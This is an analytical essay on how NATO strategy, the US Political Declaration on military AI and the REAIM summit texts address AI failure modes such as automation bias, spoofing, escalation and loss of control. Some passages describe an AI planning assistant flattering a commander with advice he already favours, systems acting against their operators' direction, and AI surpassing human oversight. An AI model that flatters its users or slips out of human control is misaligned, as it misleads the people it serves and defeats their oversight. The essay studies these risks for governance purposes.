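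NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the target for finishing the certificate. NATO's November 2026 overview records the start of the work but not its completion, though an internal version of the certificate may exist.

The toolkit is harder to judge. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said in 2024 that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of its own toolkit matched to NATO's Principles, and that this version was not public (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*). The American original is public. CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a webinar from a Pentagon information centre, includes a "Common Failure/Mishap List" and an analysis of harms among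 its examples of tools. The *Responsible AI Toolkit* itself includes questions about when an automated decision needs human approval and where the duties of person and machine overlap. NATO's version may well contain a similar list of failures, but outsiders cannot tell whether automation bias or escalation is on it.

The 2024 revision adds most on testing. It calls for an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation that uses centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency. DIANA had 182 such centres in 28 countries by March 2024. The summary refers to tests under "a variety of technological, procedural and operational conditions", which is a sensible precaution against brittleness. It also says that NATO needs a better understanding of what testing services and skilled testers are available. NATO's range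 for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign in March 2026.

NATO staff have named some problems in public, though mostly different ones. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a headquarters briefing given two months before the revision, listed poor data, rules that lag behind the technology, corrosion of the information space, a more complicated cyber threat and adversarial use. It also said that AI is "still a black box", which "affects the trust of decision-makers" and others. The concern is that people will trust AI too little, not too much. The official texts also favour more trust, and the review board's first aim is "Building Trust". The Autonomy Implementation Plan instead seeks "appropriate levels of trust", which leaves open the possibility that trust could be excessive.

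NATO's scientists have studied the human role in AI systems much more closely. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, a December 2025 report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), distinguishes real-time control from control that people exercise beforehand, and relates human control to the Principles. It identifies 17 methods of keeping control, from design guidelines to measures of operators' situational awareness, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. STO's summary of a separate research symposium warned against letting human factors become "the first victim of speed (again)".

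The reply is therefore partly right, because NATO as an organisation knows more about these hazards than it says in its strategies. But secrecy is a weak explanation for leaving out terms as general as "automation bias" and "escalation", since an enemy would learn nothing about any particular system from them. Disagreement among the allies may explain the omissions better. Oktenli notes that NATO's expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control" while the United States rejects it, and the phrase appears in neither strategy. Before the July 2026 summit in Ankara, Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former NATO cyber policy leader, said that allies avoid formally discussing topics that lack consensus, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

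### Newer texts and the Maven Smart System

NATO's texts since 2024 are mainly about speed of adoption. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed at The Hague in June 2025, sets a maximum of 24 months for bringing new technological products into the armed forces and encourages allies to "accept risk". The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 orders that the use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the Principles (NATO, 2026). The allies made a firmer promise in 2021, when they committed themselves to AI "in accordance with" those Principles.

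The digital strategy's principles and objectives name none of the six failure modes. Staff are to receive training in working with AI, "ensuring responsible use and trust in machine-supported operations", which again implies automation bias at most. The strategy's sample measures of progress include gains in effectiveness from AI, but not the number of errors or accidents. The list of named hazards has therefore not grown since 2021.

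Support for the Principles may also have weakened. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that while competing with China, the United States has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the Principles.

NATO has put a large AI system into service, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and supports targeting, planning and faster decisions. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform*. A year later Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint headquarters in Norfolk, told Janes (2026), "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." By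 then Maven was running at two other headquarters. About 550 people have used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

Maven is decision-support software, so automation bias is the most obvious of the six risks. The US directive does not cover most software of this kind, which leaves the Principles as the main published AI rules for NATO's own use of Maven. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that Maven reached that status on 22 June 2026 and that a NATO board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Such security accreditation protects the network and its data, but it does not establish that Maven's recommendations are right or that officers check them.

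In 2021 NATO also promised "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deployed AI. Its announcement of Maven's full capability refers to extensive testing in exercises but does not mention such an assessment or any way the AI might fail. In an interview for Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, identified a danger, the "frozen middle" of officers who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint" than use the new system.

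## The US-led Political Declaration

NATO's Principles apply only within the alliance. The U.S. State Department sought wider support for similar commitments with a Political Declaration, which it unveiled on 16 February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces that version, which lists twelve practices. After consulting allies, American officials replaced it in November with the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The two-page text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosts online, has ten measures, labelled A to J.

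The Declaration's scope is much wider than that of the US directive. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include not only weapons but also decision-support systems and payroll and recruitment software. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. Their commentary is the closest thing to an explanation from the drafters, though they write that they want to promote the Declaration.

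### Measures A to J

| Measure | What states should do | Failure mode and grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adopt and implement the principles | None |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to comply with international law | None |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | None in particular |
| D | Minimise unintended bias in AI | None (the bias is in the machine) |
| E | Ensure that relevant personnel take appropriate care | None in particular |
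| F | Let defence personnel audit methods, data sources and documentation | None in particular |
| G | Train users and those who approve use | Automation bias: named |
| H | Give AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and build it for them | Brittleness and goal misspecification: implied |
| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness; monitor systems that keep learning | Degraded safety features: described. Brittleness and hijacking: implied |
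| J | Detect and avoid unintended consequences; be able to switch systems off | Loss of control (no time to intervene; system acts against direction) and goal misspecification: implied |

Measure G calls for training "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The term appears in neither version of the US directive nor in NATO's public strategies, so the Declaration, a diplomatic text, is more explicit on this point than the Pentagon's own directive. The Declaration's wider scope may explain the difference, since it covers advisory software, where automation bias matters most. Steene and Jenks define automation bias as over-trust that leads people to agree "reflexively or thoughtlessly" with a machine's recommendations. Their definition fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. Training is the only remedy in the measure, and it can worsen the problem, as the Patriot crews'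 training before 2003 suggests.

Measure I addresses a hazard that the older texts barely mention. A system that keeps learning in service can lose a safety feature that worked when testers approved it. The measure describes this mechanism when it calls for monitoring to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". For example, an air-defence program that holds fire when a radar track resembles an airliner may begin to do so less often after updating itself during weeks of drone raids, although nobody has edited the rule. This failure is closely related to brittleness, but here the system changes as well as its surroundings.

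The Political Declaration mentions neither spoofing nor an enemy. Auditors who examined data sources under measure F might find poisoned training data, and a lenient reader could take "security" in measure I to cover false signals as well as intruders. But the US directive and NATO's 2021 strategy both discuss enemy action at length. The most likely reason for the difference is that the State Department wanted any willing government to sign, and such a group has no common adversary.

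The Declaration does not mention escalation either, but US publicity around it presented escalation as something AI might prevent. A US fact sheet quoted by Steene and Jenks suggested that AI would give decision-makers better information faster, which "could help avoid unintended escalation".

### A well-defined use can still be the wrong one

Under measure H, states should ensure that AI has well-defined uses and that engineers build it "to fulfill those intended functions". This wording equates the defined use with the intended function, but in goal misspecification the two differ. Steene and Jenks come close to this problem when they warn that a poorly defined use makes unintended functions and outcomes more likely. Vagueness is one source of bad specifications, but a precise specification can also be wrong. The criteria by which the Patriot mistook the British Tornado for a missile were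 exact enough for a computer to apply. An engineer who had faithfully implemented those criteria could have claimed to satisfy measure H.

A more generous reading would take "intended" to mean whatever the designers really want. Measure H would then rule out misspecification but offer no way to find it. Measure I doesn't offer one either, because it calls for testing within the same well-defined uses. A tester who takes the pass mark from the specification will pass a system that correctly follows a bad rule. The validation that the US directive requires could expose the error. "Assurance" in measure I may include such a check, but the declaration doesn't define the word.

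Under the remaining measure, J, states should be able to respond when systems "demonstrate unintended behavior". This works against a bad objective only if someone recognises the behaviour as wrong, by a standard other than the system's own, before it causes harm. In the Patriot case, the fault became visible only after the Tornado was lost. Switching the battery off could have protected later aircraft, but it would have left troops without that defence against real missiles.

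The commentary makes a better case for measure J with the example of AI-enabled self-destruct systems on space-launch vehicles, which react much faster than people can. But such a system must also recognize when something has gone wrong. This is easy for a rocket because engineers can work out beforehand where it must not fly, whatever its mission. An equally clear test for whether a weapon has the wrong target is far harder to write, and designers who had one would already have included it in the targeting criteria.

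Switching a system off works better where harm is slow and reversible. Steene and Jenks mention software that screens personnel for promotion. If such a program pursued a badly chosen objective, staff might notice odd results after a round or two of promotions and stop using it. The commentary also notes that lawful conduct can have unintended consequences, so it considers more than malfunctions and rule-breaking. On balance, measures H and J deserve a rating of "implied" for goal misspecification. Both are sensible safeguards, but for fast weapons they depend on a correct specification or on someone noticing the fault in time.

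### From twelve practices to ten

Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the two versions in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). He regretted the loss of a clause on nuclear weapons and judged the other changes either improvements or "exceedingly minor". The improvements in the November version include a new mention of automation bias and a requirement that developers' methods be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable by them.

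Depp does not discuss other edits that weakened the safeguards. In the February draft, "appropriate care" included "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase missing from measure E. The November version also dropped the nuclear clause, so the word "control" now appears only in the preamble, in "chain of command and control". The February draft called for senior officials to oversee "all" high-consequence applications, but the November drafters cut "all". They also loosened the requirement to design systems that can detect unintended consequences and be switched off. Measure J lists these abilities as examples of "appropriate safeguards", so a government can choose different ones.

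The drafters moved a promise to keep discussing the practices to the commitments at the end of the text, although Depp writes that they abandoned it. They did remove a request that states consider how the practices should apply to exports of military AI. Exports are relevant to brittleness because a foreign buyer may use a system in conditions that its maker never tested.

### The deleted nuclear clause

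The February text asked states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and ..." decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a "cardinal proposal." Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) show in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the wording came from a paper France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in July 2022.

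There are two accounts of why the clause was dropped. According to Depp, many signatories were reluctant to endorse a limit on nuclear weapons because they thought this would help to legitimise the weapons. Su and colleagues, citing remarks by Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins at the November launch, write that consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". The accounts are compatible, since a diplomat might describe an objection of principle as a need for more talks, and neither suggests that anyone thought the danger was unreal. Depp's account is more informative, but he names neither the reluctant governments nor a source.

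More than 60 countries accepted the same wording in a different setting, the REAIM summit document of September 2024, though some of the governments that had objected in 2023 may not have been among them.

Depp expected the deletion to have little effect on American policy, because the United States had made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It had a large effect on the Declaration's list of hazards, however, because the clause was the only passage in either version with an obvious bearing on escalation. It would have earned the grade "implied". The clause also called for people to stay involved in informing the decision, which guards against a leader who formally decides but sees only what a machine has selected. The three-power paper of 2022 went further, promising procedures "allowing leaders sufficient time" to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis.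 Neither version of the Declaration included that promise, the most direct answer to unintended escalation.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But when Mexico brought a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems to the United Nations in October 2025, no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

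### How the deactivation sentence changed

Measure J has a longer history than the rest of the text. It goes back to the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, whose recommendations appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). The Pentagon's 2020 principles, NATO's 2021 strategy and both versions of the Declaration contain later forms of the same sentence.

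| Text | What to detect and avoid | Response | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | "unintended harm or disruption" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| US principles, February 2020 | "unintended consequences" | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended behavior" |
| NATO strategy, October 2021 | "unintended consequences" | Take steps, with disengagement and deactivation as examples | "unintended behaviour" |
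| Declaration, February 2023 | "unintended consequences" | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended behavior" |
| Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended consequences" | "respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" | "unintended behavior" |

Klare (2019) reports in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that the board added the words "human or automated" to this sentence after some members argued that an earlier draft left too much to chance. Klare, writing for arms-control readers, connected the principle with commanders' ability to prevent unintended escalation, especially in a nuclear crisis.

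Four months later the Pentagon adopted the sentence without "human or automated" and without "escalatory". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes in the principles to lawyers, according to the Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. His remark does not establish who cut "escalatory", or why. The cut removed the sentence's only prompt for engineers to test whether a system might escalate a crisis, though a lawyer could fairly have called the word redundant, because "behavior" already includes escalatory behavior. "Consequences" is also broader than "harm or disruption" and gives testers a less specific idea of what to look for.

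The February 2023 version follows the American sentence of 2020 almost word for word. In November the drafters drew on NATO's sentence instead, in which deactivation is one example of a response, and copied its closing words about "when such systems" misbehave. Measure D changed in the same way. In February it called for "deliberate steps" against bias, the Pentagon's phrase, and in November for "proactive steps". Depp reads the new adjective as a sign that governments wanted to fix bias before it shows. A simpler explanation is that the drafters took the phrase from NATO's principle on bias, which Steene and Jenks quote in their commentary and which opens with the words "Proactive steps".

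Negotiators who need dozens of signatures have good reason to reuse language that many of the governments have already approved. The Declaration's use of "unintended behavior" is therefore weak evidence that each signatory had thought about machines acting against instructions. Its mention of automation bias is better evidence of deliberate choice, because someone had to add it to a draft that didn't include it.

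### Endorsements, objections and present standing

The United States had announced no other supporters of the declaration by the end of October 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Three weeks later, Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, gave the total as 47. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) put it at 51, including the United States, by January 2024. Su and colleagues count 58 by late November 2024. Most endorsements thus came in the first month, and about eleven followed over the next year.

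In March 2024, more than half the signatories were European, though others came from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. India, Israel and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, had not signed. Depp, who supports the Declaration, conceded that "talking only to those who already agree does little to change behavior".

In February 2023 an official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons. Klare, a senior fellow at the Arms Control Association, found the principles commendable in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), but warned that any state could endorse them and "then violate them with impunity".

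The November revision did not resolve that objection. Signatories promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each decides what is appropriate. The audits in measure F are for a state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks stress that outsiders are not entitled to them. They defend the text as "only a first step" towards norms that would develop through regular meetings and shared practice. That plan was reasonable while the meetings continued. The first, in March 2024, drew 161 participants from 60 countries and produced plans for three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

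Just Security reports that the process stopped in 2025 under President Donald Trump. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, objecting that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime". In February 2026, it also declined to sign the declaration of the third REAIM summit (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

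The administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, and the other signatories' promises do not depend on it. But the United States no longer convenes the Declaration's meetings or recruits members, so nobody is refining the ten measures or pressing signatories to report on them. The deactivation sentence remains in force within the Pentagon through the 2023 directive.

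## The REAIM summit texts of 2023, 2024 and 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits. The three held so far have produced a Call to Action in The Hague in February 2023, a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, and Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. None of these documents is binding. Diplomats wrote a new text each time, so the series shows how a shared list of risks changed over three years. All three texts name escalation, which the US directive, NATO's strategies and the Political Declaration leave out.

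### The Hague, 2023: escalation and the risk of adopting AI too late

The preamble to the REAIM Call to Action lists several worldwide concerns: the "potential unreliability" of AI systems, human involvement, unclear liability, "potential unintended consequences" and "the risk of unintended escalation". Only escalation is specific enough to count as named. Unreliability, for example, could mean brittleness, a coding error or a worn-out sensor. The call's supporters also admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the effects of military AI.

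The numbered paragraphs add more about the people who use AI. Paragraph 13 describes automation bias when it refers to reliance on AI systems. Paragraph 12 calls for human oversight that allows for "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This describes one form of loss of control, in which people cannot judge or intervene in time. Neither later summit text mentions lack of time as a limit on the people in charge.

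Paragraph 8 also treats late adoption as a risk. Governments that adopt AI too slowly may suffer "a military disadvantage", while those that adopt it without enough research, testing and assurance may cause "inadvertent harm". Late adoption is not an AI failure mode, because the harm comes from a better-equipped enemy and not from an AI system or its users. But the risk affects how much testing a government will tolerate. A navy that spends six more months testing a mine-detection program in muddy water is less likely to field a brittle system, but its ships go without the program in the meantime. The drafters offered no way to weigh the two risks against each other.

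### Seoul, 2024: risks that come from governments

The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action groups risks by source. Some originate in the technology, such as "design flaws" and unintended consequences of biased data or algorithms. Others come from misuse. A third group comes from AI's interaction with conflicts and regional stability, and includes an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict.

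An arms race and a lower threshold for conflict fall outside the six failure modes because governments choose to build weapons and to fight. They still make the failure modes more likely, since a government that fears falling behind has a reason to cut testing short. Miscalculation is more closely related to the failure modes because it is a common cause of unintended escalation. A government miscalculates when it misreads an opponent, for example because a warning system has misclassified an exercise as an attack.

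Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, on weapons of mass destruction, stresses the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire them, which is again deliberate misuse. It also says it is "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

The United States had dropped this clause from its Political Declaration a year earlier, according to Depp because of an objection about legitimising nuclear weapons. The Seoul drafters added that the clause was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addresses the objection and suggests that better wording could overcome at least some of the resistance.

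The REAIM Blueprint is weaker than its predecessor on the people who use AI. It drops the warnings about reliance and lack of time. Instead, paragraph 9 says that personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI. If "adequately" also applies to "trust", the phrase leaves room for healthy scepticism, but it does not warn officers who already trust a system too much. Paragraph 12 keeps a milder version of the concern about late adoption, stressing that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation.

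Deception by an enemy is also left out. Electronic warfare is listed among the important uses of AI, but there is no mention that an enemy's electronic warfare could mislead an AI system.

### A Coruña, 2026: data poisoning, emergent behaviours and superintelligence

The first paragraph of REAIM Pathways to Action lists four risks: "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation". "Loss of control" appears here for the first time in the series. The rest of the document is also more technical than the two earlier texts.

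This text pays much more attention to adversaries. Paragraph 11 warns of cyber threats and "adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs". Paragraph 17 calls for protection against data "poisoning or other manipulation", including by terrorist groups, whereas the Seoul text mentions terrorists as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. This text does not use the word "spoofing", but data poisoning is a related form of attack, so the grade rises from "absent" to "named".

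Under paragraph 14, governments should consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", meaning abilities or habits that developers did not program or expect and that may become visible only when a system is in use. Governments should also update risk assessments as systems, operating environments and threats change, which helps guard against brittleness. The obligation is light because the paragraph begins "Consider risk assessments".

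Paragraph 11 adds a call to anticipate advances that "may outpace assurance methods". Its examples are artificial general intelligence (AGI) "or even" artificial superintelligence, neither of which the earlier texts mention. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them.

This paragraph describes a practical problem for testers. Suppose a test centre evaluates a planning assistant on 500 scenarios, and experienced officers score its plans. This works while the officers are better planners than the machine. Once the machine is better, they may be unable to tell an excellent plan from one with a hidden flaw, so a good score is weaker evidence that a plan is sound. The paragraph does not predict that such a system would turn against its users.

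The 2026 text omits the arms race, the lower threshold for conflict, weapons of mass destruction and the nuclear clause, all of which were in the Seoul text. It lists less "exposure of personnel to danger" as a benefit of AI, but a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a fight, which is one way the threshold for conflict could fall. The 2026 list covers technical failures better than the Seoul list, but leaves out the rivalry that could lead governments to field systems before they are ready.

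Escalation is still among the named risks, and paragraph 23 now proposes voluntary confidence-building measures against "misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation". These include crisis-communication arrangements, which governments need only consider setting up. If two countries' uncrewed patrol boats collided, a hotline would let each government explain that it had not ordered an attack, but this would help only if they talked before either side's forces responded.

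### Which loss of control the 2026 text supports

The REAIM text does not define "loss of control", so its meaning has to be inferred from the rest of the document. The term could mean hijacking, but it probably does not, because the text uses other words for what outsiders might do, such as "cyber threats", "manipulation" and "compromise". There is also little support for reading it as humans having too little time. Paragraph 12 says that the degree of human involvement should reflect factors such as training and fatigue, but it does not mention speed.

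The best-supported meaning of the phrase is a system that acts against its operators' direction. Emergent behaviours are by definition unplanned, and a system that has developed beyond what its tests covered may do things that its operators neither want nor know how to prevent. The phrase and both concerns are new in the 2026 text.

There are two reasons for caution. First, neither passage mentions a system resisting or ignoring an instruction, and the document has no provision for switching off a misbehaving system, unlike the Pentagon's principles, NATO's 2021 strategy and the Political Declaration. Paragraph 9 mentions "decommissioning", but that means retiring a system at the end of its life. Second, the phrase appears next to "escalation", so some delegates may have been thinking of governments losing control of a crisis.

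The ambiguity may have helped the negotiations, since a delegate worried about hackers and one worried about superintelligence could both accept the phrase. A system acting against direction counts as "named", though this grade is less certain than usual. Hijacking is "described" in the passages on manipulation, and lack of time to intervene is "implied".

### Automation bias and goal misspecification

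None of the three texts contains the term "automation bias", though the 2023 text comes closest. The 2026 text says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It also recommends a familiarisation phase before operational use and calls for industry to work on user interface design. These safeguards are sensible, and so is the mention of fatigue, because tired people check less carefully. But they do not describe automation bias. An officer who approves forty recommended targets in a row without opening the imagery still has the formal power to decide, and the software has not replaced anyone.

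Dozens of governments, including the United States, had accepted the term in the Political Declaration of November 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, so it was not too controversial for diplomats.

No passage in the three texts describes goal misspecification. The closest phrase is "design flaws" in the REAIM Blueprint, which covers a badly chosen objective but also a confusing screen or a weak battery mount. The 2026 text mentions "emergent behaviours", but those are behaviours the designers did not expect, and a misspecified system may do exactly what they wrote. The Patriot that destroyed the British Tornado, for example, applied its written criteria.

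The 2026 text calls for testing systems against requirements and tying them to "defined use cases" for which they have passed validation. Testing against requirements would not reveal that a requirement is wrong, but validation might, if the people doing it check what commanders need as well as what the specification says. Wrong requirements therefore count as "implied" in this text.

| Failure mode | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
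|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Described: "reliance on the AI systems" | Implied: training, human involvement | Implied: support for human judgement, training |
| Spoofing and other manipulation | Absent | Absent | Named, as data poisoning |
| Brittleness | Implied: testing before adoption | Implied: testing and monitoring | Implied: defined use cases, updated risk assessments |
| Escalation | Named | Named | Named |
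| Loss of control: hijacking | Absent | Implied: cyber security | Described: manipulation of models and outputs |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | Described: "constraints in time and capacities" | Implied: human involvement | Implied: human factors |
| Loss of control: system acts against direction | Implied: safeguards and oversight | Implied: human control over the use of force | Named, on the likeliest reading |
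| Goal misspecification | Implied: "unintended consequences", testing | Implied: "design flaws", validation | Implied: validation |

The 2023 grade for goal misspecification is generous because it rests on a broad phrase and a general call for testing. The table also shows that coverage of enemies and of misbehaving systems grew, while the two clearest statements about human limits, both from 2023, became vaguer in later texts.

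### What the Global Commission told governments

Governments had a fuller list of failure modes available before they met in A Coruña. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the main report of the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), covers all six. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission, a group of experts chaired by Byung-se Yun of South Korea, at the first summit.

The commissioners named automation bias and defined it as users' tendency to "uncritically accept a system's recommendations", even against other evidence or legal duties. They distinguished it from related problems such as anchoring, in which an early machine estimate of civilian casualties keeps influencing officers after better data arrives, and deskilling, in which commanders who rely on software gradually lose the ability to make such assessments themselves. They also warned that the speed of AI could turn humans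 into "mere rubber stampers", a loss of control caused by lack of time.

The GC REAIM report names brittleness in a table of common machine learning weaknesses, alongside data poisoning and back doors (hidden ways into a model). It also mentions spoofing as a threat to nuclear command systems connected to wider networks. It describes two ways AI can contribute to escalation. AI can shorten decision time and obscure an opponent's intentions, which makes misjudgement more likely. AI can also make a nuclear power fear a fast strike that destroys its arsenal, giving it a reason to strike first. The report adds that better early warning could have the opposite effect by giving leaders more time.

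The same table comes close to explaining goal misspecification. It attributes false but plausible answers, and answers that merely agree with the user, partly to "limitations in the model's training objectives". For example, if developers train a planning assistant to give answers that officers rate highly, and officers prefer agreement, the assistant may learn to tell a commander who favours an attack that the attack will work. The assistant would then be meeting its training objective while giving bad advice. The report doesn't apply this mechanism to a weapon or a battle plan, but it deserves the grade "described".

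The commissioners are less comfortable with the idea of machines escaping human control. In a separate box on AGI, they describe the possibility that machines "could surpass human control" and eliminate human agency or even humanity, but they call such scenarios speculative. Elsewhere they insist that nobody should label something a risk because of what systems could "potentially do". They justify including AGI partly by arguing that the military debate about it already affects stability, whether or not anyone builds it.

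Many of the governments in A Coruña knew this material. The defence ministries of Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom sent comments while the commission was drafting its report, and all six countries later endorsed Pathways to Action. The kind of document therefore explains the absence of the term "automation bias" better than ignorance does. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office reissued the US directive without the term, also sat on the drafting committee of the commission's report, which defines it.

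### The recommendations that states did not take up

Paragraph 4 of the 2026 text takes note of the commission's report. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the commission's secretariat, presents this as proof of a "direct contribution" to policy and also records that five commissioners presented the report to the summit's plenary (HCSS 2026). In diplomatic language, however, "taking note" of a report means acknowledging it without endorsing its contents. The commission may still have had some influence, since the 2026 text is the first summit text to mention data poisoning, emergent behaviour and AGI, all of which appear in the report. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the summit process, also belonged to the commission's advisory group.

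*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two analysts at RSIS, a Singapore research institute, concludes that the states took up only two of the report's five core recommendations. These were to ground military AI in ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The states left out a permanent dialogue on military AI and a central network of experts, probably because new institutions cost money, the analysts think.

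The remaining recommendation was a legally binding agreement that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. RSIS finds its absence unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Their reluctance explains the lack of a binding agreement better than it explains the disappearance of the non-binding clause. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed that clause's wording in 2022, and the United States accepted it again in Seoul. The reason for the deletion is still unclear.

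The commission's proposal is also less ambitious than it sounds. It covers only the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the Seoul clause also covered the actions that inform that decision. Its heading calls for agreement "at a legally binding level", but the explanation below would allow national policy declarations, which a later government could usually reverse. Disagreement within the commission may have narrowed the proposal. In GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a note to the UN Secretary-General from earlier in 2025, only "a number of" members described AI in nuclear command systems as a red line.

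Two further proposals deal directly with failure modes. The first is a binding agreement on preventing military AI incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement set rules for how United States and Soviet ships and aircraft should behave when they met in peacetime, after a series of accidents in the 1960s. GC REAIM attributes the agreement's success to its focus on one route to war, an accidental encounter that escalates. A modern version might set a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels. The states in A Coruña chose voluntary measures instead.

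The second proposal is for "termination obligations", which developers would have to consider from the design stage. The commissioners cite a civilian guideline that requires operators to shut down a system once meaningful human control is no longer possible. Such a duty would have provided a remedy for "loss of control", the summit's new phrase.

### Who endorsed the texts

According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed the Call to Action and 63 endorsed the Blueprint. RSIS reports that the United States supported both texts, while China supported only the Call to Action. Waldersee writes for Reuters that around 60 nations "excluding China" backed the results of the two summits. That sentence treats the two texts as one "blueprint", so the RSIS account, which separates them, is more reliable for 2023.

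Support fell in 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, and the number had reached 40 by 26 February. A later list from the Spanish foreign ministry, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, about two-thirds of them European. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on it. Poland and the three Baltic states, all NATO members that border Russia, are not on it.

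Neither the United States nor China signed, and Waldersee gives no official explanation from either. The best evidence of the United States' reasons is its vote in late 2025 against a UN resolution on military AI, which it feared would lead to global governance. China had already declined to endorse the Seoul text, and it still did not sign after the nuclear clause was removed, so that clause was probably not its only objection.

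Delegates spoke more openly about why other countries hesitated. Several told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relations, made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS analysts mention the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies as sources of that tension. They reject the idea that UN talks had drawn governments away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions as well.

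The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing limits, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had accepted them. He said that the speed of Russia and China made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. The same concern about late adoption had appeared in 2023, but without named rivals.

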